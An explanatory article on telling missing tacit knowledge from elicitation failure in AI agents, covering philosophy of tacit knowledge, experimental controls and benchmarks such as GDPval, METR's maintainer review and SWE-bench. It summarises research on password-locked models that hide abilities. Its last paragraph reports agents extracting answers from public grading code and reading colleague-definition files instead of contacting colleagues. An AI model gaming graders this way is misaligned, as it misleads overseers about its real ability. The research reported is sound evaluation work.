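# Telling missing tacit knowledge from elicitation failure in professional AI tasks

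## What are tacit knowledge and elicitation failure?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a practitioner uses but has not stated, either because nobody wrote it down or because nobody can put it fully into words. An experienced bookkeeper may notice that an invoice looks odd before she can say why. The term comes from philosophy and now appears in discussions of why artificial intelligence (AI) does worse at professional work than its exam results would suggest. Leading models score above 90% on undergraduate-level test questions in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, but systems that do well in controlled tests often perform worse in real conditions.

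One explanation for such a failure is that the system lacks tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of the trade. Another is elicitation failure, in which the system has the needed knowledge and ability but its set-up does not bring them into use. Both produce the same bad work, but missing knowledge has to be supplied, while elicitation failure calls for a change to the instructions, the tools or the training. Benchmarks do not always help to tell the two apart, since OpenAI left tasks with extensive tacit knowledge out of GDPval, its test of professional work.

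### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already set out the reasoning. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts, which she relies on while attending to the ride. If she turned her full attention to them, she would ride worse or fall off. Polanyi extended the point to intellectual skills. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

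Polanyi argued that people can teach skills without being able to tell everything they know, because every instruction leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by his own intelligent effort. What the pupil discovers in doing so is what the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi accepted that study can reveal some of the hidden parts of a skill. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the muscular acts involved, but a learner who has mastered these separately must still discover how to combine them.

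That concession leaves the slogan ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, points out that "cannot tell" might mean that a person cannot tell something at a particular moment, that nobody ever could, or that a person can put each part into words but never all of them at once. A firm that wants to write down what its staff know is likely to succeed under the first reading but not the second.

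Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. It attacks the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. Ryle's main argument is that this view leads to a regress. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do sensibly or stupidly, and if doing it sensibly required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Rules are also general, so knowing a rule is not enough to apply it well to a particular case. A soldier who endorses Clausewitz's strategic principles, for example, must also be competent to apply them before he is a shrewd general. Ryle concludes that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*).

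Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson dispute this distinction. They argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Critics answer with the example of a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a truth about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Defenders reply that knowing how requires grasping the truth in a specially practical way, a notion that several philosophers find obscure. Whichever side is right, the example shows that someone can receive a correct description of a method and still be unable to use it. Anyone who tries to improve a human or AI worker's performance by providing a manual has to account for this.

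The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject in the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser that others had already made to work. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and all those who succeeded had got a crucial part of what they needed from personal contact. Collins later concluded that people had been using "tacit" for different things, which his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divided into three kinds.

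Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Replying to reviewers in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins writes that it is tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to know. For example, a payroll clerk may know that one director's expense claims always come in through his assistant, but never tell her replacement because it does not occur to her that the replacement might not know.

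Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do. Collins discusses touch-typing, an example from office work. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they used to learn the keyboard.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living and working in that group. Examples include knowing how blunt an email to a long-standing client may be, or how large a discrepancy an accounts department may leave alone. Collins's own example is the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far the finished product may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard is social.

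Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He says nobody can do this for collective knowledge as far as we can foresee, though he allows that some future genius might prove him wrong. He also observes that all three kinds feel the same to the person who lacks them and mostly occur together. Watching a newcomer fail therefore will not show which kind the newcomer lacked.

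*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's account confuses a person's knowledge of a task with the task itself. Some of the laser builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that it had to be short, and it is hard to see what knowledge, tacit or otherwise, anybody had of that lead. Collins also counts cycling as less tacit than Polanyi thought because a robot might balance by a formula, but the robot's method does not change how a human cyclist knows how to ride. The objection seems sound, and it implies that a bookkeeper's inability to explain how she does a job does not show that a computer program cannot do it another way.

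### What "tacit" means in discussions of AI

Writers on AI use "tacit" more loosely than philosophers do. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) present a system from their company, Pheo, meant to capture a professional's "tacit methodology" by distilling it into structured assets. They concede in the limitations section that much of what experts know is hard to put fully into words. The word therefore covers knowledge whether or not it can be written down. It helps to distinguish unstated facts, unwritten conventions, and skills that are hard to put into words.

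Missing case information is an unstated fact about one client, file or request. For example, a business owner may have promised a supplier early payment over the telephone and told nobody else. Even an excellent accountant could not work this out from general expertise.

Some conventions apply to a whole class of tasks but are seldom written down. For example, people who close a company's books each month know to check the documents that arrive in the first days of the next month, because some of them belong to the month just ended. Practitioners could write down most of these conventions if asked, but they rarely do because everyone around them already follows them.

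Polanyi mainly had in mind skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing that a set of accounts is a little too smooth or judging how much explanation a nervous client needs. A practitioner can describe part of such a skill and give examples, but can't describe all of it.

Only facts and conventions can be conveyed in writing. A fact takes a sentence and a convention takes a page or two, provided that the reader can apply what it reads, a condition that comes from Ryle. Collins classes both as relational tacit knowledge. People learn skills that are hard to put into words mainly by practicing under the supervision of someone who already has them. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents are worked examples and further training.

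### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

The AI systems discussed here are built on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A prompt is the instructions and material a user or developer gives the model. An agent is a language model that takes many steps toward a goal, using tools and reading the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works through uncertain outcomes "with little to no human oversight". A tool is anything the model can use to look something up or to act, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet program or a store of notes.

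The scaffold is the software that surrounds the model and connects it to its tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as passing information between the model and the outside world and structuring the model's reasoning and planning. The paper also stresses that a model inside a scaffold receives a much larger and more complex stream of input than a model answering single questions. A model may therefore answer a question correctly when asked in isolation but get the same matter wrong in the middle of a long job.

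Researchers often grade the work with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Weber and Taneja's rubric has six, including "actionability", on which an answer scores high if it gives a clear and realistic next step. A second language model scores the answers.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, such as finished work by experts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods change the model itself, which a new prompt or tool does not.

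Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can already do, by prompting, scaffolding, tools or light training. Models can have abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) built such models by fine-tuning language models to hide some of their abilities behind a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities fully, and sometimes it also recovered abilities locked with a different password. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations.

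Greenblatt and Roger knew the ability was there because they had hidden it, but someone who watches an agent fail at real work cannot be sure that it has the ability it needs. Performance also depends heavily on the examples and prompt used in a test, so it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Repeated attempts give one kind of clue. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

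pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds in one try out of five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of about 67%. A large difference between the two figures suggests that the agent has the ability but applies it unreliably. The difference can also reflect luck, because guessing at random on a question with two possible answers gives a pass@5 of about 97%.

### An invented example: the rebate in the wrong month

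Suppose that on 12 April an agent is preparing the March accounts of a small catering wholesaler. The wholesaler uses accrual accounting, which records income and costs in the month they belong to, regardless of when the paperwork or money arrives. One supplier gives a 5% rebate on each month's purchases. The wholesaler bought £120,000 of goods from this supplier in March, earning a £6,000 rebate. The supplier's credit note is dated 9 April, and the agent books the rebate in April. This overstates March's purchases by £6,000, and a reviewer using a rubric marks the entry wrong.

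At least six explanations fit this one error.

- A fact about the case was missing. The credit note shows only an amount and a date, and the owner had settled the terms of the rebate with the supplier over the telephone.
- Know-how was missing. The terms were among the agent's papers, but the agent did not have the bookkeeper's practice of asking, for each late credit note, which month earned it.
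- Know-how was present but unused. The same model, when someone asks it in isolation where a rebate on March purchases belongs, answers "March". Two hundred documents into the job, it goes by the printed date. This is elicitation failure, and teachers know its human counterpart in the pupil who can recite vocabulary in a test and cannot find the words in conversation.
- A record was out of reach. The supplier agreement spells everything out, but it sits in a document store that none of the agent's tools can open. Somebody did write the fact down, so access would be enough.
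- The agent could not carry out the steps. It had settled on March, but the accounting software had already closed that month. The agent failed to reopen it, and the entry landed in April.
- The grader was wrong. The wholesaler and its accountant had agreed to book small rebates on receipt, and the author of the rubric did not know of the agreement. April was correct.

Several of these can apply at once. If an agent lacks both the supplier agreement and the habit of checking which month a credit note belongs to, supplying only one may still leave the rebate in April.

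## How can an experiment tell the explanations apart?

When an agent books the March rebate in April, a researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one thing about the agent's situation and running the job again. If the agent books the rebate in March once it can open the supplier agreement, the missing agreement probably caused the error. If it still chooses April, something else is wrong, possibly in addition to the missing agreement.

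An intervention shows that the agent already had the knowledge only if the intervention did not supply it. Suppose a new prompt includes an instruction to ask which month earned each late credit note, and the agent then gets the rebate right. The agent may have already known to ask this and needed a reminder, or it may have learnt it from the prompt.

### Ordering interventions by what they add

The table ranks the main interventions roughly by how much task-relevant content each one gives the agent.

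| Intervention | What it adds | In the rebate example |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, or "check your work" | Almost nothing about the task | The agent does the March accounts again |
| Permission to ask | A way to get facts, if the agent thinks to ask for them | The agent may send questions to the owner |
| Access to records | The facts, mixed in with everything else on file | The agent can open the document store |
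| Full information | The facts that matter, already picked out | The prompt states the terms of the rebate |
| Written know-how | A general method for this kind of task | A page on closing the books explains how to treat late credit notes |
| Training | Whatever the training examples contain | The model trains on several hundred finished month-end accounts |

Retries add the least information, but only if the researcher does not use the answer key to choose among the attempts. An agent that gets the rebate right once in five tries has shown that it can produce the right entry but not that it can recognise it, and the wholesaler has no grader to pick it out. Telling the agent "Check your work" also gives it a slight hint that there may be a mistake.

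Letting the agent ask questions is informative because it has to work out what to ask. If it asks the owner which month's purchases the credit note covers and then books the rebate correctly, it lacked a fact but had the know-how to notice the gap. Giving the agent full information removes that step, because somebody has already decided which facts matter. A bookkeeper who puts the rebate terms at the top of the file has done part of the job. An agent that succeeds with full information may still be unable to find the same facts in a complete document store.

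Written know-how can be shorter than a bundle of case facts, but it ranks higher because it applies to a whole class of tasks and directly supplies what the agent may be missing. If an agent improves after reading a page of bookkeeping practice, the improvement shows that it can use the page, but not whether it already knew the contents.

Training is the hardest intervention to interpret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that fine-tuning sometimes brings out an ability the model already had and sometimes teaches a new one. The two cases can look identical before training, and in both the model may improve as it sees more data. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much task-relevant information training stores in the model. The intuition is that a handful of examples cannot contain a whole profession's know-how, so if ten finished sets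 of accounts produce a large improvement on very different accounts, the model probably had most of the ability already. This fits Greenblatt and Roger's finding that, after they hid an ability in a model, a few good demonstrations could recover it.

### Controls

The basic control is a paired run, in which the agent does the same task with and without the help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test skill files, written packages of know-how that an agent can read while it works. Each attempt starts in a fresh copy of the same computing environment, and the researchers aim for three attempts per task in each condition.

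Pairing matters because agents do not seek help at random. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of such experiments, cites a study by Cho and Park in which agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they did not. The agents had been retrieving skills on easier tasks. When Cho and Park compared these runs with runs of the same tasks without skills, agents succeeded less often when they retrieved a skill.

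Researchers can also misjudge the effect of help if they look only at the runs in which the agent opened it. Zhang gives the example of a useless skill and an agent that succeeds half the time with or without it. If the agent happens to open the skill only in runs that are going to succeed, those runs have a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% for independent runs of the same tasks without the skill. The useless skill then appears to add 50 percentage points. Comparing all runs, including those in which the agent never opened the skill, avoids this error. It also captures any effect of listing a skill's name and description in the prompt, which can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the file.

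Two further checks establish that the withheld item matters. A necessity check confirms that the agent fails without the item, and a sufficiency check confirms that it succeeds with it. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps a task only if models pass at most 5% of the time without asking for the missing details and at least one model passes close to 90% of the time with all of them supplied. If an agent can guess the rebate terms, withholding them tests very little. If the agent still gets the accounts wrong when given the terms, it may be unable to carry out the steps, or the grader may be wrong.

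A leakage check tests whether the help contains the answer. A help page can include know-how, such as "find out which month earned each late credit note", but not the answer itself, such as "book the £6,000 rebate in March". Li and colleagues reject skill files that contain details such as expected outputs or numbers specific to one task.

Answers can also leak into a model's training data before the experiment begins. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that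 it remembered the parameter from the software's later history. A researcher who saw only that the model passed might have concluded that it had a programmer's sense of what the project needed.

Finally, any help makes the prompt longer, which can affect performance by itself. An experiment can control for this with a text of equal length that lacks the know-how, like a placebo. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, did so on a pool of roughly 2,000 programming and data-processing tasks. They gave models no skills, three skills that a keyword search had found in a large library, or three irrelevant skills of similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model they ran on the full pool, passed 87% of tasks without skills, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the irrelevant ones, counting only tasks it had a chance of solving. Sha and colleagues attribute the drop to the added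 length, because the irrelevant skills lowered the pass rate almost as much as the retrieved ones. Without this control, the retrieved skills might have looked like bad advice. For the three other models, the retrieved skills made no statistically significant difference.

They then built tasks that depended on arbitrary conventions, such as a made-up checksum, explained only in an accompanying skill. All four models scored 0% without that skill, and the irrelevant text did not help. With the right skill, they scored between 72% and 100%. The contrast shows that the design can detect missing knowledge. It provides little evidence of how often professional work depends on such knowledge, because the researchers invented the conventions, so no model could have known them.

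Wording is another possible confounder. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrites the same skills in four styles, including general principles and a step-by-step checklist, while trying to hold the content constant. According to the paper, length, order and emphasis may still differ between versions.

Help can also give an agent more computing time. Zhang describes a study of web-browsing agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from added know-how often disappeared once the ordinary agent could take 15 steps instead of 10 and received a trimmed version of each web page. Zhang treats the extra computation as part of the intervention, which is reasonable for a firm deciding whether to adopt the whole package. But testing whether the agent lacked knowledge requires comparing agents that have similar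 amounts of computation.

### Measuring how much of the gap closed

A gain of ten percentage points means different things at different starting points. Normalised gain adjusts for this by measuring the share of the remaining failures that an intervention removes:

g = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p_before and p_after are the success rates without and with the intervention. Li and colleagues take the measure from Richard Hake's 1998 study of physics teaching. To use invented numbers, an agent that improves from 20% to 60% has removed half of its failures, so g is 0.5. An agent that improves from 80% to 90% has gained only ten points, but it has also removed half of its failures and has the same g.

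Near the top of the scale, small changes in score produce large values of the normalised gain, g. An agent that falls from 90% to 80% has doubled its failures and gets a g of −1. The formula also sets the maximum at 100%, which may not be attainable. Suppose an agent scores 20% without permission to ask, 40% with permission and 60% with full information. Its normalised gain from asking is 0.25, although asking closed half of the gap to its full-information score. Reporting both the normalised gain and the share of the gap closed helps.

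An average gain can also hide tasks on which the help did harm, but chance differences between runs make those tasks hard to count. Zhang considers a case where the help has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time on every task. A researcher runs each task three times with help and three times without, then counts a task as harmed if the runs with help had fewer successes. The two sets tie with probability 20/64, so the runs with help come out worse with probability 22/64. About 34% of tasks therefore appear to be harmed, and adding more tasks does not remove the error. It does not bias the average over all tasks, because false losses and false gains cancel out. For individual tasks, Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for each difference and reporting separately the tasks that are clearly worse and those that might be.

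### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should shift belief between the explanations. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose exactly one of four explanations is true, and each starts with a probability of 0.25. The researcher adds a generic "check your work" prompt with nothing in it about credit notes. If the know-how is present but unused, the prompt closes the gap with probability 0.6. Under each of the other explanations, it closes the gap by luck with probability 0.05.

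If the gap closes, the probability that the know-how was present but unused becomes

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.1875 = 80%.

| Explanation | Before the test | If the gap closes | If it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how present but unused | 25% | 80% | 12.3% |
| Know-how missing | 25% | 6.7% | 29.2% |
| Case information missing | 25% | 6.7% | 29.2% |
| Record out of reach | 25% | 6.7% | 29.2% |

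Success with a generic prompt is strong evidence that the know-how was present, since it is twelve times as likely in that case as under any other explanation. Failure is weaker evidence, because the prompt fails 40% of the time even when the agent has the know-how. Failure also leaves the other three explanations equally likely, and more generic prompts won't distinguish them. The researcher has to add something that would help under only one of these explanations, such as access to the document store.

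The calculation also shows why the content of the prompt matters. Suppose the prompt had explained how to treat late credit notes, so that it was as likely to close the gap for an agent that lacked the know-how as for one that had it but didn't use it. Success would then leave "unused" and "missing" at about 46% each. The agent's work would improve, but the researcher would be no closer to knowing which of the two explanations was right.

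### When more than one thing is missing

Some interventions help little unless they are combined. In another invented example, an agent handles 20% of late credit notes correctly. It handles 25% with access to the supplier agreements (A), 30% with a page of bookkeeping know-how (B), and 70% with both. To benefit much from either, the agent has to think to consult the agreements and be able to open them.

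Each intervention's credit depends on the order in which the researcher adds them. If A comes first, it adds 5 points and B adds the other 45. If B comes first, it adds 10 points and A adds 40. One researcher could therefore report that the agent mainly lacked know-how, and another that it mainly lacked access, from the same agent and tasks. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points to A and 27.5 to B, which is a fair way to divide the credit but doesn't show that neither does much alone. If the separate effects had added up, the agent would have reached 35% with both interventions. It reached 70%, and the extra 35 points come from combining them.

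It is therefore better to test and report all four combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of interventions, and six interventions that can each be on or off give 64. An option that needs fewer tests is to test each intervention alone, test all of them together, and then remove them from the full set one at a time. In the example, removing either A or B from the full set lowers the score by at least 40 points, which reveals a dependence that testing each one alone did not show.

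### What counts as the gap?

Researchers have to decide how to measure the gap before asking whether an intervention closes it. Work can pass every explicit test and still fall short of what an expert would accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this difference using SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an agent is given a description of a real software problem and writes a patch, which an automated grader tests. In the original projects, a programmer submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the code, decides whether to merge it.

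METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 AI-written patches, which came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted the first time. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points lower before it. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers'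 inconsistency.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

Only some of the rejections look like a lack of tacit knowledge. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which are often unwritten. They rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem, which are ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. The 24-point difference therefore cannot measure missing tacit knowledge.

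METR attaches several caveats. The agents had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do. It thinks better prompting and elicitation could probably resolve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also reviewed old problems, without the automatic checks that normally run on pull requests. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

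Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI explains in a separate analysis that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 tasks it checked. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that models tended to fail, and METR did not choose its 27 at random.

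Tests and expert acceptance suit different purposes. Tests are easy to run and give the same result each time, but they cover only what someone thought to specify. Experts also apply unwritten standards, though somewhat inconsistently. An instruction to follow the project's style might make the work acceptable to many maintainers without changing any test results, so a researcher who used only tests would wrongly conclude that the instruction had no effect.

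METR's study compares two ways of judging the same patches without changing anything about the agents, so it measures a gap but doesn't show what causes it. A follow-up could give one group of agents a general instruction to match the project's conventions and another group a written guide to those conventions. If the general instruction worked as well as the guide, the agents probably either knew the conventions already or could work them out from the surrounding code.

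## Do better prompts and scaffolds close the gap?

A general instruction or a better scaffold can improve an agent's work without telling it anything about the case. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI systems with experienced professionals, OpenAI researchers measured how much they could improve GPT-5's results by changing its prompt and scaffold. In a separate experiment, they shortened the task descriptions to see how much worse it would do.

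### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mainly digital occupations, ranging from law to nursing, that earn the most in total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, which takes about seven hours on average to produce.

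For the published tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled copies of the model's work and the human's. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. When more experts re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated GPT-5's version better about 23% of the time.

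An agent exactly as good as the professionals would win about half of GDPval's comparisons, so closing the gap means reaching a win rate of about 50%.

### A prompt with compulsory checks

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, many of them obvious. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt to prevent them. It requires the agent to take five steps before handing anything in:

1. Convert every document, slide deck and spreadsheet into images.
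2. Look at each image for text or graphics that are cut off, overlapping or hard to read.
3. Run automatic checks for faults such as blank pages, and check any page limit.
4. Summarise what the request asks for and match it to the parts of the work that supply it.
5. Open the final files to confirm that they are the right ones and that they work.

If a check reveals a formatting fault, the agent must fix it and repeat the steps. The prompt also includes advice on style and software, such as keeping the closing message to four sentences.

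The researchers also improved the scaffold by letting the agent fetch web pages from its container, the isolated computing environment where it works. They added best-of-four sampling, in which the agent produces four submissions and a second copy of GPT-5 picks the best. That copy had the request, the reference files and the submissions, but no answer key, so a business could use the same method.

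| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs with black squares in place of characters | Over half | None |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| Agents that inspected their work as images | 15% | 97% |
| Win rate against professionals | | 5 percentage points higher |

The rise in inspections is good evidence of elicitation failure. GPT-5 could already turn a slide into an image and look at it, but it rarely did until the prompt required it. In the PowerPoint result, however, 64% of the files had serious errors even though almost every agent inspected its work. Either the agents missed the errors or they saw them and could not fix them, and an instruction to look harder may not help with either.

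The black squares are harder to interpret. The prompt bans an unusual hyphen character that displays badly on some computers, and it requires the agent to make PDFs with LibreOffice because other programs sometimes leave odd marks. One of these instructions probably removed the squares. Both are practical tips that an experienced assistant would pass on to a new one, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5 already knew what to do. The prompt also includes a warning that links don't work on the page where graders will view the submission, which no agent could infer.

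It is also unclear how much of the five-point gain came from the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues credit prompting in their text, but mention both prompt-tuning and scaffolding in the chart's caption. Choosing the best of four submissions could raise the win rate even if the prompt had no effect. Runs with the prompt alone and with best-of-four alone would settle this. The researchers also wrote the prompt after seeing how GPT-5 failed on GDPval. They say it is not tailored to any one question, but a test on a different benchmark would better show how far it generalises.

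How much of the gap five points closes depends on the target. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 has a win rate of 39%. If the experiment started near that figure, five points would close only about 8% of the gap to a 100% win rate (a normalised gain of 0.08), but almost half of the gap to parity with the professionals, which is roughly 50%.

### More reasoning

Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Patwardhan and colleagues ran GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, at low, medium and high effort, and found that more effort improved performance.

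This is the GDPval test that best isolates unused ability, because the setting adds nothing to the prompt. Any improvement has to come from knowledge the model already had or files it could already read. The test doesn't show which, since a model working with more effort may recall a professional convention, read a spreadsheet more carefully or catch an arithmetic error.

In the prompt experiment, the compulsory checks make an agent do more work on each submission, and best-of-four sampling quadruples the number of submissions. Some of the five-point gain may come from this extra computation.

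### Shorter prompts

GDPval's requests are unusually thorough. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter versions, on average 42% as long, which left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular difficulty working out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with those in the main results.

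The drop shows that the full prompts had supplied part of the work, but the cuts removed several kinds of help at once. They removed the location of figures, which an agent could find by searching the files; guidance on how to approach the problem, which is know-how; and the preferred format, which may be known only to the client.

In the rebate example, a full prompt might say that the terms are in the supplier agreement, that each late credit note belongs to the month in which the rebate was earned, and that the owner wants a one-page summary. An agent without these details could fail by missing the agreement, using the wrong month or writing six pages. Restoring one detail at a time would show which ones it needed. Professionals should also attempt the task without these details, since they would probably do somewhat worse than with the full prompt too.

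Everyday requests are often shorter still. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 tasks from healthcare and finance, each with a folder of files and a brief message like one a colleague would send. The messages average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's published tasks. In one task, an investment fund is a new client, and the agent has to say whether anything should stop its first reports from going out that day. Somebody entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

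The request in that task doesn't mention prices or currencies. A prompt that explained how to approach the problem might include an instruction to check the unit of every price, which would give away much of the answer. Any benchmark with detailed instructions has this problem, because choosing what to check is part of a professional's skill. But Finley and colleagues did not run the same tasks with longer requests, so their results don't measure how much the short requests lower performance. The best of the 30 systems they tested met every grading criterion in only about a quarter of its attempts.

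GDPval also excludes much of the work where tacit knowledge would matter most. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Experts rated 89% of the published tasks as well specified. A better prompt may therefore raise GDPval scores without helping on work that depends on unwritten conventions. High scores are also weak evidence that models have the tacit knowledge of these professions.

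The other exclusions matter too. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used simulated workers to estimate how much time chatbots could save across the US economy. Apart from built-in limits, such as being unable to do physical work, they identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles to saving more time. They also note that GDPval's 44 occupations make up less than 5% of all US occupations.

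### Changing the scaffold

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that requires them to navigate a project's files on their own. Bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 projects, then wrote 480 tasks based on them. Each project has 166 files on average. All the agents receive the same short standing instructions, which contain no compulsory checks.

Vidgen and colleagues had each agent attempt every task eight times, though they did not compare scaffolds. GPT-5.2 completed 23% of tasks on a single try, 40% in at least one of eight tries and 11% in all eight. If every task were equally hard for the model, a 23% success rate per try would predict 88% within eight tries. The actual figure of 40% shows that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for it. GPT-5.2 succeeded on some tries and failed on others for 29% of tasks, and a prompt that makes it more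 careful has the most room to help on these. It never completed 60% of the tasks, and by the eighth try, further attempts were adding almost nothing.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on the same 480 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The task descriptions, basic prompt and stopping rules were the same across conditions. In one condition, the agent had a fixed set of 20 tools for handling files, email, spreadsheets and so on. In another, it had only a shell, a command line where it could write and run its own programs.

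With the shell, the average rubric score rose by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.7), and the share of tasks agents completed in full rose from about 24% to about 29%. The agents with the shell processed only a little over half as much text, so more computation does not explain the gain.

The shell provides no case facts or professional advice, but it lets agents write programs to analyse files. Agents with the fixed menu could not do this, so some of their failures may have come from being unable to carry out the steps. Mak and colleagues also tested agents that wrote programs that could act only through the menu's tools. Their scores did not differ detectably from those of agents that used the menu directly, so being able to program was not enough to produce the gain. The shell also gives more direct access to the files, and developers train leading models to use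 it, so familiarity may explain part of its advantage.

The shell helped much more with some types of work than others. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, it raised the average score by 24.6 points and removed about 45% of the shortfall from a perfect score, compared with about 10% on APEX-Agents. Within APEX-Agents, corporate law was the field least sensitive to the choice of tools. Mak and colleagues suggest that a flexible way of running commands helps more with coding and moving between applications than with reasoning about a professional field.

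A more powerful scaffold can also make it easier for agents to cheat. While developing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found that some agents with shell access extracted answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading code, and others read the files that defined their simulated colleagues instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both routes before the runs they report. Otherwise, cheating would have made shell access appear to bring out more ability than it did.

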